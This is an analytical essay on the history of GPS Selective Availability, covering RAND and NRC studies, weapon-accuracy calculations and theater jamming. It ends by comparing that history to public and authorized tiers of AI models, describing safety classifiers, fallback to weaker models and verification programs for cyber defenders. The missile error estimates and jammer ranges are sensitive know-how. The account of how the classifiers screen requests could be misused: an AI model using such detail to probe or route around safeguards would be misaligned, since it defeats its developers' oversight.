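
SA placed an extra burden on these systems and created users who needed correction only because of it. WAAS had to devote much of its limited message capacity to keeping up with the dither, which left less room for safety information. Aviation Today reported that WAAS's designers also had to include complex software to handle SA. The National Research Council named emergency vehicles and the recording of accident sites among the applications that used DGPS but could have managed with 30-meter accuracy.

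Those users helped pay for the networks that undermined the policy. In a joint summary for Congress, the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration argued that SA encouraged the spread of differential systems. In their RAND study, Pace and colleagues more cautiously called this possible. They expected a market for DGPS with or without SA, since some customers would always want more accuracy than GPS alone could give.

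In 1993 a joint task force of the Defense and Transportation departments asked for a study to determine the best national system of corrections. *A Technical Report to the Secretary of Transportation on a National Approach* (DeBolt, Ketchum and colleagues, 1994) compared five combinations of networks on performance, cost and security. The security scores took into account factors such as who could get access and how easily someone could jam the signal. One option would have encrypted all WAAS corrections, creating a new authorized tier on top of the degraded public one.

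The study recommended an open WAAS and a nationwide beacon network if security was not the overriding concern. If security came first, it favored keeping the nationwide beacons but limiting WAAS to the less demanding phases of flight and using local stations for precision landings. It did not choose encryption in either case. The study left the choice between economic benefit and security to the government, but advised the FAA to continue WAAS as planned in the meantime.

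Pace and colleagues explain why controls on WAAS were unattractive. Encryption and steerable antennas would have added cost and complexity to a system meant to be cheap and open to all. Receiver manufacturers feared losing sales, and allied governments disliked a civil navigation aid that the military could switch off. An open system was also politically risky, because two other countries at war might both use American corrections to aim their weapons.

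### How much skill an enemy needed

The Defense Department's case for SA assumed that enemies were unlikely to take the trouble to use DGPS, and that American forces could jam or destroy local stations if they did.

The National Research Council disputed both points. An enemy could buy or build a local station cheaply and install it in less than an hour. The station could avoid detection by transmitting at low power, spreading its signal over many frequencies or sending it in very short bursts. The committee therefore expected American forces to have trouble finding such stations in peacetime or in war. It added that an enemy might not need its own station, since commercial and government services already gave accuracies approaching 1 meter in most of the world's populated areas.

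This last point seems the most damaging to the department's case. Each new civilian network left less for an enemy to do, because using a correction system requires only a receiver and perhaps a subscription, not the skill to design one. A company could in principle cut off a hostile customer, but Pace and colleagues warned that a commercial provider might not be American (Racal was British) and might not follow Washington's instructions.

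The RAND team also examined how far corrections from beacons like the Coast Guard's would carry. At these medium frequencies, a signal travels directly to receivers in line of sight and also follows the curve of the earth as a ground wave. At night, when an absorbing layer of the upper atmosphere thins, part of the signal bounces off a higher layer and comes down much farther away. A civil engineer would plan coverage around the dependable ground wave, but a military planner could wait for dark and use the longer range.

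To measure the difference, the team simulated 120-watt transmitters in Northeast Asia. It calculated signal strength every 10 kilometers along lines radiating from each site, in summer and winter and at four times of day. It did this for several altitudes because a missile or an aircraft receives a stronger signal than a vehicle on the ground. A network of 13 sites covered large parts of the region, with wider coverage at midnight than at noon. The simulation measured only whether a receiver could pick up the signal. Accuracy would have been worse at the longest ranges, and the user would still have needed to receive the same satellites as the station.

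The team partly agreed with each side. Hunting down a network of small transmitters would be difficult, as the National Research Council said, and an enemy could protect them by placing them next to hospitals. Jamming them looked relatively simple, as the Defense Department said, but it might be politically impossible in the tense period before a war, when ships and aircraft depended on the same signals for safety. A station in a neutral country posed a worse problem, because an attack on it could widen the conflict. Pace and colleagues therefore wanted allies to control any networks that crossed borders, with agreements to limit the networks' operation in a crisis.

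The department's position also had a practical merit that the committee did not address in its rebuttal. Many American receivers still needed the civilian signal to lock onto the military one, so jamming GPS itself would have hurt American forces too. Jamming a beacon that sent corrections on its own frequency would not have hurt them, so while SA was on, they could deny an enemy accurate positions by blocking only the corrections. WAAS threatened this advantage because it would send its corrections on the same frequency as the civilian GPS signal. One option that DeBolt and colleagues studied would have moved the corrections to another frequency.

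How much an enemy could gain from correction depended on the weapon. Pace and colleagues found that it would add little to the accuracy of ballistic missiles, whose other errors were too large. They estimated that half of the shots from an advanced short-range missile would land within 600 meters of the target without GPS, within 215 meters with the degraded signal, and within 160 meters with an undegraded one. Differential corrections would improve on that too little to justify a radio link to the missile.

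Correction made a difference for cruise missiles. Given the target's precise location, a cruise missile using the degraded signal had a low chance of destroying a small, soft target such as a wooden building, but a high chance with DGPS or with SA off. To destroy a small, hard target such as a sturdy industrial installation, it needed DGPS. Correction was therefore most useful to an enemy against small, fixed targets, and SA protected those targets only as long as enemies didn't bother to use it.

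Neither Pace and colleagues at RAND nor the National Research Council pointed to an enemy that had adopted DGPS. Pace and colleagues thought that few countries could make full use of GPS in war, and that nearly all of them were American allies. But they estimated that weapons using DGPS could appear within 12 to 18 months where correction networks existed. The National Research Council thought the American military might need up to three years to prepare to fight while the civilian signal was jammed. Waiting for proof that an enemy had adopted DGPS could therefore have left the United States without a replacement for SA when it needed one.

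## Why the degradation ended in 2000

By 1995, anyone with a correction station could defeat Selective Availability (SA), the Defense Department's policy of degrading the civilian GPS signal, and the department had no replacement ready. Experts questioned SA in two studies that year, but the government took another five years to end it.

### From the 1995 studies to the switch-off

The National Research Council wanted the deliberate error set to zero at once. Pace and colleagues at RAND found no compelling economic or security reason either to keep the error in peacetime or to remove it, and advised keeping it for the time being. They said the president and the secretary of defense could end it later, after consulting other countries and demonstrating other ways to deny GPS to an enemy.

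Congress was less patient. A defense bill before the Senate in July 1995 told the secretary of defense to turn SA off by May 1, 1996, unless he submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering American forces or civilians, and for receivers that could better withstand jamming.

President Clinton ordered a review of GPS policy on June 2, 1995, according to the Clinton Library's *Presidential Decision Directive National Science and Technology*. The resulting directive, dated March 28, 1996, said he intended to end SA within a decade, on a schedule that gave the armed forces time to prepare. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reported that the directive also required the military to find ways to prevent hostile use of GPS "without unduly disrupting or degrading civilian uses". The directive was closer to RAND's advice than to the National Research Council's, since it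 made the end of SA depend on having a replacement.

The directive required yearly reports to the president on SA, beginning in 2000. The Clinton Library's *2015-0517-M* (2026), a declassified file, lists an April 26, 2000 memo from Defense Secretary William Cohen to the president's national security and science advisers with a recommendation on discontinuing SA. Five days later, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the degradation would stop at midnight. The policy ended with the first yearly review, six years before the deadline.

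Nobody needed a new receiver to benefit from the change. Reference stations from Antarctica to Norway recorded the error disappearing within a minute or two, at about 12:05 a.m. Washington time on May 2. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a US government page, compares a full day of positions before and after the change at one station in Erlanger, Kentucky. The radius containing 95 percent of the positions shrank from 45.0 meters on May 1 to 6.3 meters on May 3.

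If the deliberate and accidental errors were independent, SA alone accounted for √(45.0² − 6.3²) ≈ 44.6 meters of the 45.0-meter error, or 98 percent of the squared error. The National Research Council's error budget had put SA's share at 90 percent. The Erlanger receiver used two frequencies to correct for the atmosphere, which most civilian receivers could not do, so ordinary users gained somewhat less. Still, the result was closer to the earlier tests without SA than to the committee's estimate of 30 meters.

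The satellites could still add the error, and the government soon had reasons to consider it. On September 17, 2001, six days after the September 11 attacks, the board that managed GPS stated that the United States had not used SA since May 2000 and did not intend to use it again. The board reaffirmed the civilian signal's availability in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. On September 18, 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*. Until then, a president could have reversed the 2000 decision with an order.

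### How much protection SA gave

SA may have ended because it did little for American security. Pace and colleagues tested SA's security value by estimating how much it reduced the accuracy of different weapons.

A ballistic missile burns its engine for about a minute and then coasts, so its landing point depends mainly on its speed and direction when the engine stops. GPS helps chiefly by measuring velocity at that moment. SA degraded this measurement too, from an error of about 0.1 meters per second to about 0.3. The resulting miss, for each meter per second of error, is approximately

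ΔR/ΔV = (2V / g) × sin 2γ

where V is the speed when the engine stops, γ is the angle of climb and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an advanced missile with a range of 600 kilometers, V is about 2,400 meters per second and γ is 45 degrees, so each meter per second of error moves the impact by about 500 meters. The velocity error therefore contributes about 150 meters with SA and 50 without it.

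The team assumed another 150 meters of error from re-entry, separation of the warhead and uncertainty about the target's location, none of which GPS could correct. Combining the two by adding their squares gives:

- With SA: √(150² + 150²) ≈ 212 meters
- Without SA: √(50² + 150²) ≈ 158 meters

This simple calculation nearly reproduces the team's results of about 215 and 160 meters. It also shows why differential correction would add so little, because the other errors would keep the total at about 150 meters even with a velocity error of 0.05 meters per second or less.

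Older missiles had larger errors that GPS could not fix. A Scud B, the Soviet design behind most missiles in developing countries, missed by hundreds of meters because its engine did not cut off precisely and because wind and air density pushed it off course during re-entry. GPS could improve its accuracy by about 20 percent, and SA hardly changed that. The table gives the radius around the target that would contain half the shots. For the first two missiles, the figures with GPS apply the team's percentages to its baselines.

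| Missile | Range | Without GPS | Degraded GPS | Undegraded GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud B | 300 km | 730 m | about 580 m | nearly the same |
| No Dong 1 (North Korea) | 1,000 km | 1,850 m | about 1,390 m | nearly the same |
| Advanced short-range missile | 600 km | 600 m | 215 m | 160 m |

Even the advanced missile gained little in practice from an undegraded signal. Its chance of landing within 50 meters of its target would rise from about 4 percent to 6 or 7 percent.

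SA mattered more for cruise missiles, which navigate throughout their flight. Without GPS, a cruise missile relies on inertial navigation, which tracks the missile's movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers and drifts as small errors accumulate. The drift would exceed the error of degraded GPS after about two minutes with an inertial system that a developing country could buy legally, and after about ten with a better, export-controlled one. On a long flight, even the degraded signal would therefore correct most of the drift. It was accurate enough to attack an airfield, a port or a warehouse, and more than accurate enough for a missile carrying a biological weapon.

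An undegraded signal would help against small targets only if the attacker knew where they were, and many important small targets move. When the RAND team assumed that the attacker was wrong about the target's location by 50 meters, the chance of destroying it was low regardless of signal quality.

In the team's detailed results, SA protected small soft targets but made little difference for small hard ones. The chapter's summary reverses this. The detailed results make sense if the undegraded signal is accurate to 20 or 30 meters, the range the team gave. But at the accuracy measured in Kentucky in 2000, an undegraded signal would have been nearly as good as a corrected one, and SA would have protected both kinds of target from an enemy without corrections. The study may therefore have underestimated SA's value against cruise missiles.

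Small arsenals also limited the threat. Pace and colleagues estimated that likely adversaries had between a few tens and a few hundred precision weapons. They expected an attacker to assign two to six missiles to each important target, so 100 missiles would cover between 17 and 50 targets. By comparison, the United States fired 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the Gulf War, a small part of the precision weapons it used. They concluded that leaving SA on or turning it off would not materially change American plans for air and missile defense, because the military would have to defend against chemical and biological warheads anyway.

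The argument that SA gave little protection is convincing for ballistic missiles but less so for cruise missiles, against which SA's protection depended on enemies not using corrections. But all of this was known in 1995, so it explains why the government could give up SA but not why it waited until 2000.

### The Gulf War and Haiti

SA had been on for less than five months when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The government set SA to zero that September to support the war and returned it to the standard level on July 1, 1991, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, notes that officials prepared for the 2000 announcement. The National Research Council describes the wartime error as "very low" and says the government reduced it again during the initial occupation of Haiti in 1994. According to the Council, the government reduced the error both times because American forces did not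 have enough military receivers.

According to some later accounts, American troops in the Gulf struggled with the degraded signal. Given the dates, this could have happened only in the first weeks of the deployment. The error had been off, or nearly off, for about five months when the ground offensive began in February 1991.

The Defense Department's case for SA assumed that American forces had keys and so would lose no accuracy. In both operations many did not have them, and the government had to choose between leaving its own troops with degraded position readings and giving the enemy accurate ones too. It turned SA off, in the kind of conflict for which the department had designed it. The shortage persisted, and in 1995 Pace and colleagues found indications that American forces were using tens of thousands of civilian receivers.

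The government restored the full error after both operations, which suggests that the Gulf War did not set SA on a path to being ended. The shortage of keyed receivers was also a reason to buy more of them, which would have helped SA work as intended.

The shortage of keyed receivers also made it harder to replace SA with jamming. Under SA, troops with civilian receivers could still navigate to within 100 meters, but jamming the civilian signal would leave them with no GPS at all. The military therefore needed keyed receivers even more for jamming than for SA. The shortage, which the Gulf War had revealed as a weakness in SA, helps explain why the Defense Department wanted years to prepare before ending the policy.

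### The civilian costs

The consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton produced the best-known estimate of what SA cost civilians. The National Research Council reported that the firm forecast a North American market for GPS receivers and systems of around $64 billion "by the year 2004" without SA, against $42 billion with it. These totals are cumulative, although the Council's wording suggests annual sales. Dyment (1995), in *Appendix E Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton*, labels the charts as the cumulative market for the ten years from 1994 to 2003. Pace and colleagues also describe the totals as cumulative, though they give the period as 1994 to 2004. Over ten years, the $22 billion difference is about $2.2 billion a year.

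Equipment made up 47 percent of the forecast total, and the rest included software, correction services and data communications. Dyment expected the free signal to keep getting more accurate once SA ended, from 20 meters to 15 with a second civilian frequency and then to 5 with better ground control of the satellites. Some of the extra $22 billion may therefore reflect these later improvements, although they would have been of little use with SA on.

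Pace and colleagues at RAND doubted that the effect would be so large. The forecast, as they read it, assumed that people would buy many more receivers at any given price if the signal were more accurate. American and Japanese manufacturers believed that sales depended more on lower prices. Some American firms were also ambivalent about ending SA because the degraded signal gave customers a reason to buy differential correction equipment and services. Pace and colleagues concluded that keeping SA would cause no obvious economic harm, and that ending it might bring no dramatic benefit beyond the growth already under way.

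Later figures are more consistent with RAND's skepticism. In 1995 the US GPS Industry Council, a trade group, projected that American GPS sales would reach about $8.5 billion in 2000, assuming SA stayed on. When SA ended, the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the market at $8 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that SA did not prevent rapid growth.

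The White House expected the market to double to more than $16 billion in the next three years, which is growth of about 26 percent a year. Pace and colleagues had used 25 percent for the early 2000s in a rough projection with SA still on. The official forecast is therefore little evidence that ending SA would speed up growth, although neither figure is evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

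Sales are a poor measure of the benefit because people who already owned receivers got better positions for free. The White House gave the example of a car on one of several parallel highways. The car's GPS position could be off by 100 meters, too much to show which road it was on, so makers of navigation systems had to add software that matched the car's path to a map. Hikers, fishermen and emergency services also stood to gain. Aviation Today observed that differential correction had made SA increasingly irrelevant to surveyors and to pilots landing in poor visibility. The policy therefore mainly burdened people whose needs did not justify paying for corrections, while a determined enemy could get around it.

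In aviation, the main cost was that SA made it harder for receivers to detect a faulty satellite. The National Research Council published estimates of how often aircraft could rely on this check:

| Phase of flight | Working satellites | With SA | Without SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 21 | 93.16% | 96.34% |
| En route | 24 | 99.89% | 99.98% |
| Non-precision approach | 21 | 80.89% | 91.10% |
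| Non-precision approach | 24 | 98.88% | 100.00% |

With 21 satellites working, ending SA would cut the time when the check was unavailable on an approach from about 4.6 hours a day to 2.1. With 24, it would eliminate a gap of about 16 minutes. SA therefore seriously limited the check's availability only when satellites were out of service, but the committee assumed that all 24 would be working just 70 percent of the time.

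Ending SA was also the cheapest improvement available, since setting the deliberate error to zero took only a command to the satellites. *GPS SA Event QAs*, another briefing document for the announcement, put the cost of adding a third civilian signal at just under $100 million over five years. Congress had declined for two years to fund the administration's request for civilian improvements.

### GLONASS and Galileo

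Supporters of ending SA also hoped for a diplomatic benefit. The National Research Council thought foreign users would see the move as a gesture of good faith, and that it could "potentially forestall" the development of rival satellite navigation systems.

GPS already had one rival, the Russian system GLONASS, which broadcast a civilian signal with no deliberate error. Russia expected to complete the constellation in 1995. The National Research Council reproduced a full day of measurements in which a receiver using GLONASS got much more accurate positions than one using GPS with SA on. An enemy could therefore avoid SA by using GLONASS instead of a correction station. The RAND team nevertheless expected civilians to use GLONASS only as a supplement, provided the United States kept GPS reliable and free.

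The prediction failed in Europe, its most important test. In 1995, Pace and colleagues reported that France, the European Space Agency and the French space agency had each decided against building a full system or a complement to GPS. Europe later changed course, and by 2004, four years after SA ended, the European Union's planned system, Galileo, was far enough along that the Pentagon asked its advisers to study what it would mean for GPS. The Defense Science Board's *The Future of the Global Positioning System* (2005) records that the United States and the European Union signed an agreement in June 2004 on cooperation between the two systems. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China has also built a global system, BeiDou.

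The RAND study better explains what Europeans wanted. In response to the argument that ending SA would win foreign acceptance, it noted that foreign users were more concerned about the Defense Department's control of GPS. European officials interviewed for the study had few technical problems with SA, but they did not want to base their transportation on satellites run by a foreign military. Many European states legally required navigation aids for safety-critical uses to be under state control, and it was unclear who would be liable for an accident. Ending SA would solve none of these problems.

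Japanese companies, by contrast, did not seem to care who owned the satellites. They wanted to sell receivers, so they asked Washington for a stable policy and no user fees. Some allied governments might even have preferred to keep SA on, because their own correction networks would then let them control who got better accuracy.

Pace and colleagues were right about the European objection but underestimated its force. They thought a competitor unlikely as long as the United States provided a reliable signal without direct charges. The United States did so, and Europe built Galileo anyway. Galileo might have come sooner, or with more support, if SA had continued. But SA's replacement was a way to block GPS in a chosen region, which could not have reassured anyone worried about American control.

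### Jamming one region instead of degrading the world

The replacement, theater denial, jams the civilian signal in an area of conflict and leaves it alone elsewhere. It works because GPS signals reach the ground with only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts of power, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out.

To gain an advantage, American forces had to jam the civilian code while continuing to use their own. This is possible because the civilian C/A-code occupies a band of about 2 megahertz and the military P(Y)-code a band of about 20, so noise concentrated on the civilian band affects only a small part of the military signal. Pace and colleagues explain that military receivers can filter out this noise with little loss of performance.

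Most military receivers had to lock onto the civilian code first, which left them vulnerable to jamming while they did so. According to the RAND team, a typical receiver could find the civilian code only if the jamming was no more than about 25 decibels stronger than the signal, a factor of about 300. Finding the military code directly raised the limit to 34 decibels, or about 2,500 times. Once a receiver was tracking the military code, it could withstand 54 decibels, or about 250,000 times. Because jamming weakens with the square of distance, a receiver tracking the military code could operate about 28 times closer to the jammer than one still searching for the civilian code.

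Troops could therefore lock on before entering a jammed area, but a receiver that lost the signal there might not regain it. The National Research Council and the RAND team both urged the Pentagon to develop receivers that could find the military code directly.

The White House's May 2000 fact sheet credited "new technologies demonstrated by the military" with making it possible to degrade GPS region by region. Officials had an interest in making the decision look safe, but the sequence of events supports their explanation. The weak security case for SA, the experience of the Gulf War and the burden on civilians were all well known by 1995. The 1996 directive then required the military to prepare an alternative, and SA ended at the first scheduled review after the military had demonstrated one. An assistant secretary of defense joined the civilian officials who announced the change at the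 White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000).

The government seems to have wanted to end SA because its value was low and its cost was high, and the Defense Department seems to have agreed in 2000 because of the new capability. The growing number of civilian users, more than 4 million by then, probably added to the pressure.

Theater denial spares civilians elsewhere but harms those near a conflict much more than SA did. At Erlanger, SA had made positions uncertain by 45 meters instead of 6. A jammed receiver may give no position at all. It also loses the precise time that GPS supplies, which the Defense Science Board lists among the foundations of telecommunications, banking and electric power distribution.

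Jamming also doesn't stop at the edge of a war zone. The RAND team cites tests in which a one-watt jammer disabled a commercial receiver 22 kilometers away. In open terrain, that jammer could cover about 1,500 square kilometers, roughly the area of Greater London. The range grows with the square root of the power, so a 100-watt jammer could in principle reach 220 kilometers. Hills and the curve of the earth would protect many receivers on the ground at that distance, but an airliner at cruising altitude would be in the jammer's line of sight.

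In 2003 the U.S. government said it could prevent hostile use of GPS in a theater of operations without disrupting civilian use outside it. That may be feasible with carefully placed low-power jammers, but it becomes harder as the jammed area grows. Other countries also jam satellite navigation. Interference around the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East has affected civilian aircraft and ships well beyond the fighting.

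The military wanted to separate the two services more completely by using the M-code, a new encrypted signal that puts most of its power in parts of the band away from the civilian code. This lets American forces jam the civilian code with less risk to the M-code. But the M-code came too late to have been a condition for ending SA. In 2005 the Defense Science Board expected the first satellites with new military signals to launch that year, and did not expect 24 of them before 2013. Receiver prototypes would not be ready until at least 2008.

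The board also worried about how well American forces could withstand jamming by others. Recent experience in Iraq had shown the danger, and improved cheap, low-power jammers were on sale on the international arms market. Under existing plans, the Pentagon would take 10 to 15 years to field significant numbers of better-protected receivers. The switch-off in 2000 therefore came long before American forces were fully equipped for a war in which both sides jammed.

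GPS still had two tiers after SA ended. Civilians gained roughly the accuracy that had been reserved for the military, but the encrypted signals, which are harder to jam and much harder to imitate, remained exclusive to keyed receivers. The Defense Science Board found that encryption and physical protection made military receivers more complex and expensive than civilian ones. It wanted to keep the exclusive signals, but recommended looser purchasing rules so that American forces could also benefit from the growing variety of civilian signals.

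## Public and authorized versions of one AI model

Under Selective Availability (SA), everyone received the same GPS broadcast, but approved users had keys that removed the deliberate error. Anthropic did something similar on June 9, 2026, when it released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

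Anthropic restricted the public version because models of this class are very good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Axios reported a company test in which a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Microsoft Windows. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix dangerous flaws before an attacker finds them.

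### How a request reaches the weaker model

In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for users, Anthropic describes how Fable 5's fallback works:

1. Safety classifiers check every request. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text that the user did not write can trigger them.
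2. If a classifier flags the request, it stops Fable from answering, and the system runs the request again on one of Anthropic's Opus models.
3. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Fable may then fall back again, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

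At launch, Anthropic sent all the flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. By October, it was sending those about biology and chemistry to the newer Opus 5, but still sending those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The Opus models have their own safeguards and may also refuse.

Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who build on the model have to set up fallback themselves, or their programs receive only a signal that the model has stopped. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

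The classifiers covered three subjects at launch:

- **Cybersecurity.** Anthropic blocked help with exploits and with other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving from one machine to the next inside a network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, so it diverted most requests in both fields.
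- **Distillation.** The classifiers looked for large-scale attempts to distill Fable.

Anthropic also restricted some work on developing advanced AI models, at first without telling users, and made the restriction visible after complaints, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the public version gives up

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and the company says Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. SA degraded every civilian position while it was on, whereas Anthropic can check each request and leave most users unaffected.

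Fallbacks don't affect all users equally, though. Because the safeguards select by subject, a rate of 5 percent probably means that a few specialists meet fallbacks constantly, rather than that every user meets one in every twenty sessions. In October, Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research and drug development, and it told people with routine cybersecurity tasks to expect frequent fallbacks.

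For those specialists, the gap between the tiers depends on how good the fallback model is. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent. Public users may get less than the 40 percent score suggests, because Opus 4.8 may refuse tasks it could have completed. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability for high-risk requests. That is hard to accept as a general statement given its ExploitBench score, though the most dangerous requests may be harder than the benchmark.

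Anthropic moved the boundary between the public and authorized versions on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public version could now look for flaws in software, but writing exploits, searching compiled programs for flaws, and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses) still went to an Opus model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards interrupted harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85 percent less often than at Fable 5's launch, but research and development in the life sciences still went to Opus.

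Part of what Anthropic had reserved for approved users in June therefore reached the public within three months. When the Defense Department relaxed its plans for civilian GPS in 1983, the change applied to every use of the signal. Anthropic, by contrast, could make one skill available to the public and keep a closely related one restricted.

The safeguards still affected some ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The two are the same model, so the difference of about 5 points presumably comes from tasks that the safeguards redirected to Opus.

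Anthropic released the next pair on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Both versions share one underlying model, but the public version, Fable, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is open to organizations that apply and pass a review. The two still cost the same, now $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

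The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest that the public tier now depends less on a weak fallback model. They include scores for Opus 5.5, a separate Anthropic model, with its safeguards switched off:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6% | 81.3% |
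| Binder design (proteins) | 85.1% | 82.6% |

Opus 5.5 scores within 9 points of Mythos 5.2 on all three benchmarks, whereas Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by 38 points on ExploitBench. The benchmarks differ, so these figures do not measure a trend exactly. Still, if Fable passes a dangerous request to a model as strong as Opus 5.5, the protection comes mainly from that model's safeguards and only slightly from its lower capability. Outside the restricted subjects, Fable and Mythos perform almost equally. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent.

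### Project Glasswing and the verification programs

The authorized tier began with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted for a general release, and it wanted defenders to have the model first. It chose members that defended against cyberattacks or supplied software and infrastructure that many others rely on. Anthropic names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners.

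Glasswing had about 50 members before June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic then extended it to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. The company added members periodically and consulted the US government about wider access. Existing members could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 when it came out.

Anthropic also planned a program that would let other security organizations apply more systematically. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios in June that there was no clear timeline. Soon after the launch, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it needed the government's approval to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations.

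Anthropic planned a separate program to give a small number of researchers from life science organizations the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cybersecurity safeguards in place. Glasswing members got the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Approval therefore covered a particular subject, and a trusted biologist would get no more help with hacking than an ordinary user. A GPS key, by contrast, unlocked the precise service for any use, including navigation and targeting.

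By September the two plans had become the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic had worked with the US government to enroll the first life scientists. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organizations, but the company was discussing wider access with the government, including for partners abroad. With version 5.2 in November, organizations in both fields could apply for Mythos. The cyber program also offered security teams advanced abilities on Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5, so the authorized tier now extended beyond the most capable model.

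Approved users accept more monitoring than a soldier with a keyed GPS receiver did. In June, Anthropic made it mandatory to retain all traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data and to log any access by its staff. Some customers objected to the storage, and Anthropic has since built a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. The 30-day rule remains the default for Mythos 5.2.

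Anthropic also now uses the authorized model, Mythos 5.2, in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but do not get unrestricted use of it. GPS had no equivalent, since a receiver either had an accurate position or did not.

### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI began its program two months before Glasswing. On February 5, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that combined stronger safeguards for all users with trusted access for defenders. OpenAI announced the pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Participants have included US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to two government bodies that test AI: the US Center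 for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

The tiers became more important with GPT-6 Astra in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

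OpenAI released Astra to the public, who could use it for defensive tasks such as checking code for security but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

By November 30, OpenAI ran the program as part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products, and offered three levels of access. Users without approval get the standard level, which covers reviewing and patching code and planning for threats. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malicious software or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled research on software flaws. What each level unlocks depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out for applicants:

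| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
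| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

GPT-6.2 Astra is thus a public model with standard safeguards for everyone except users with Daybreak Red. Blue approval doesn't change those safeguards, but it does loosen the ones on the older GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI has required more trust for its newer models. Anthropic moved in the other direction with Fable 5.1 by letting the public use it to search for software flaws.

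The two companies also built their authorized tiers differently. Mythos is the same model the public uses, but with fewer safeguards, much as a keyed GPS receiver uses the same signal as a civilian one. OpenAI does this too when it reduces refusals on Astra, but it also has specialized Cyber models that the public cannot use at all. These are closer to the military's separate P(Y)-code.

OpenAI judges applicants on their identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity for others. An honest applicant could therefore be rejected for having too little to contribute. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Only businesses and other organizations can apply for Red, though a few individuals have access as an exception. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

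Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to their customers. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the user or the software then has to select it for a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks the organization's security setup and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Some safeguards remain in place even with Red.

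### Models and findings that stay with the developer

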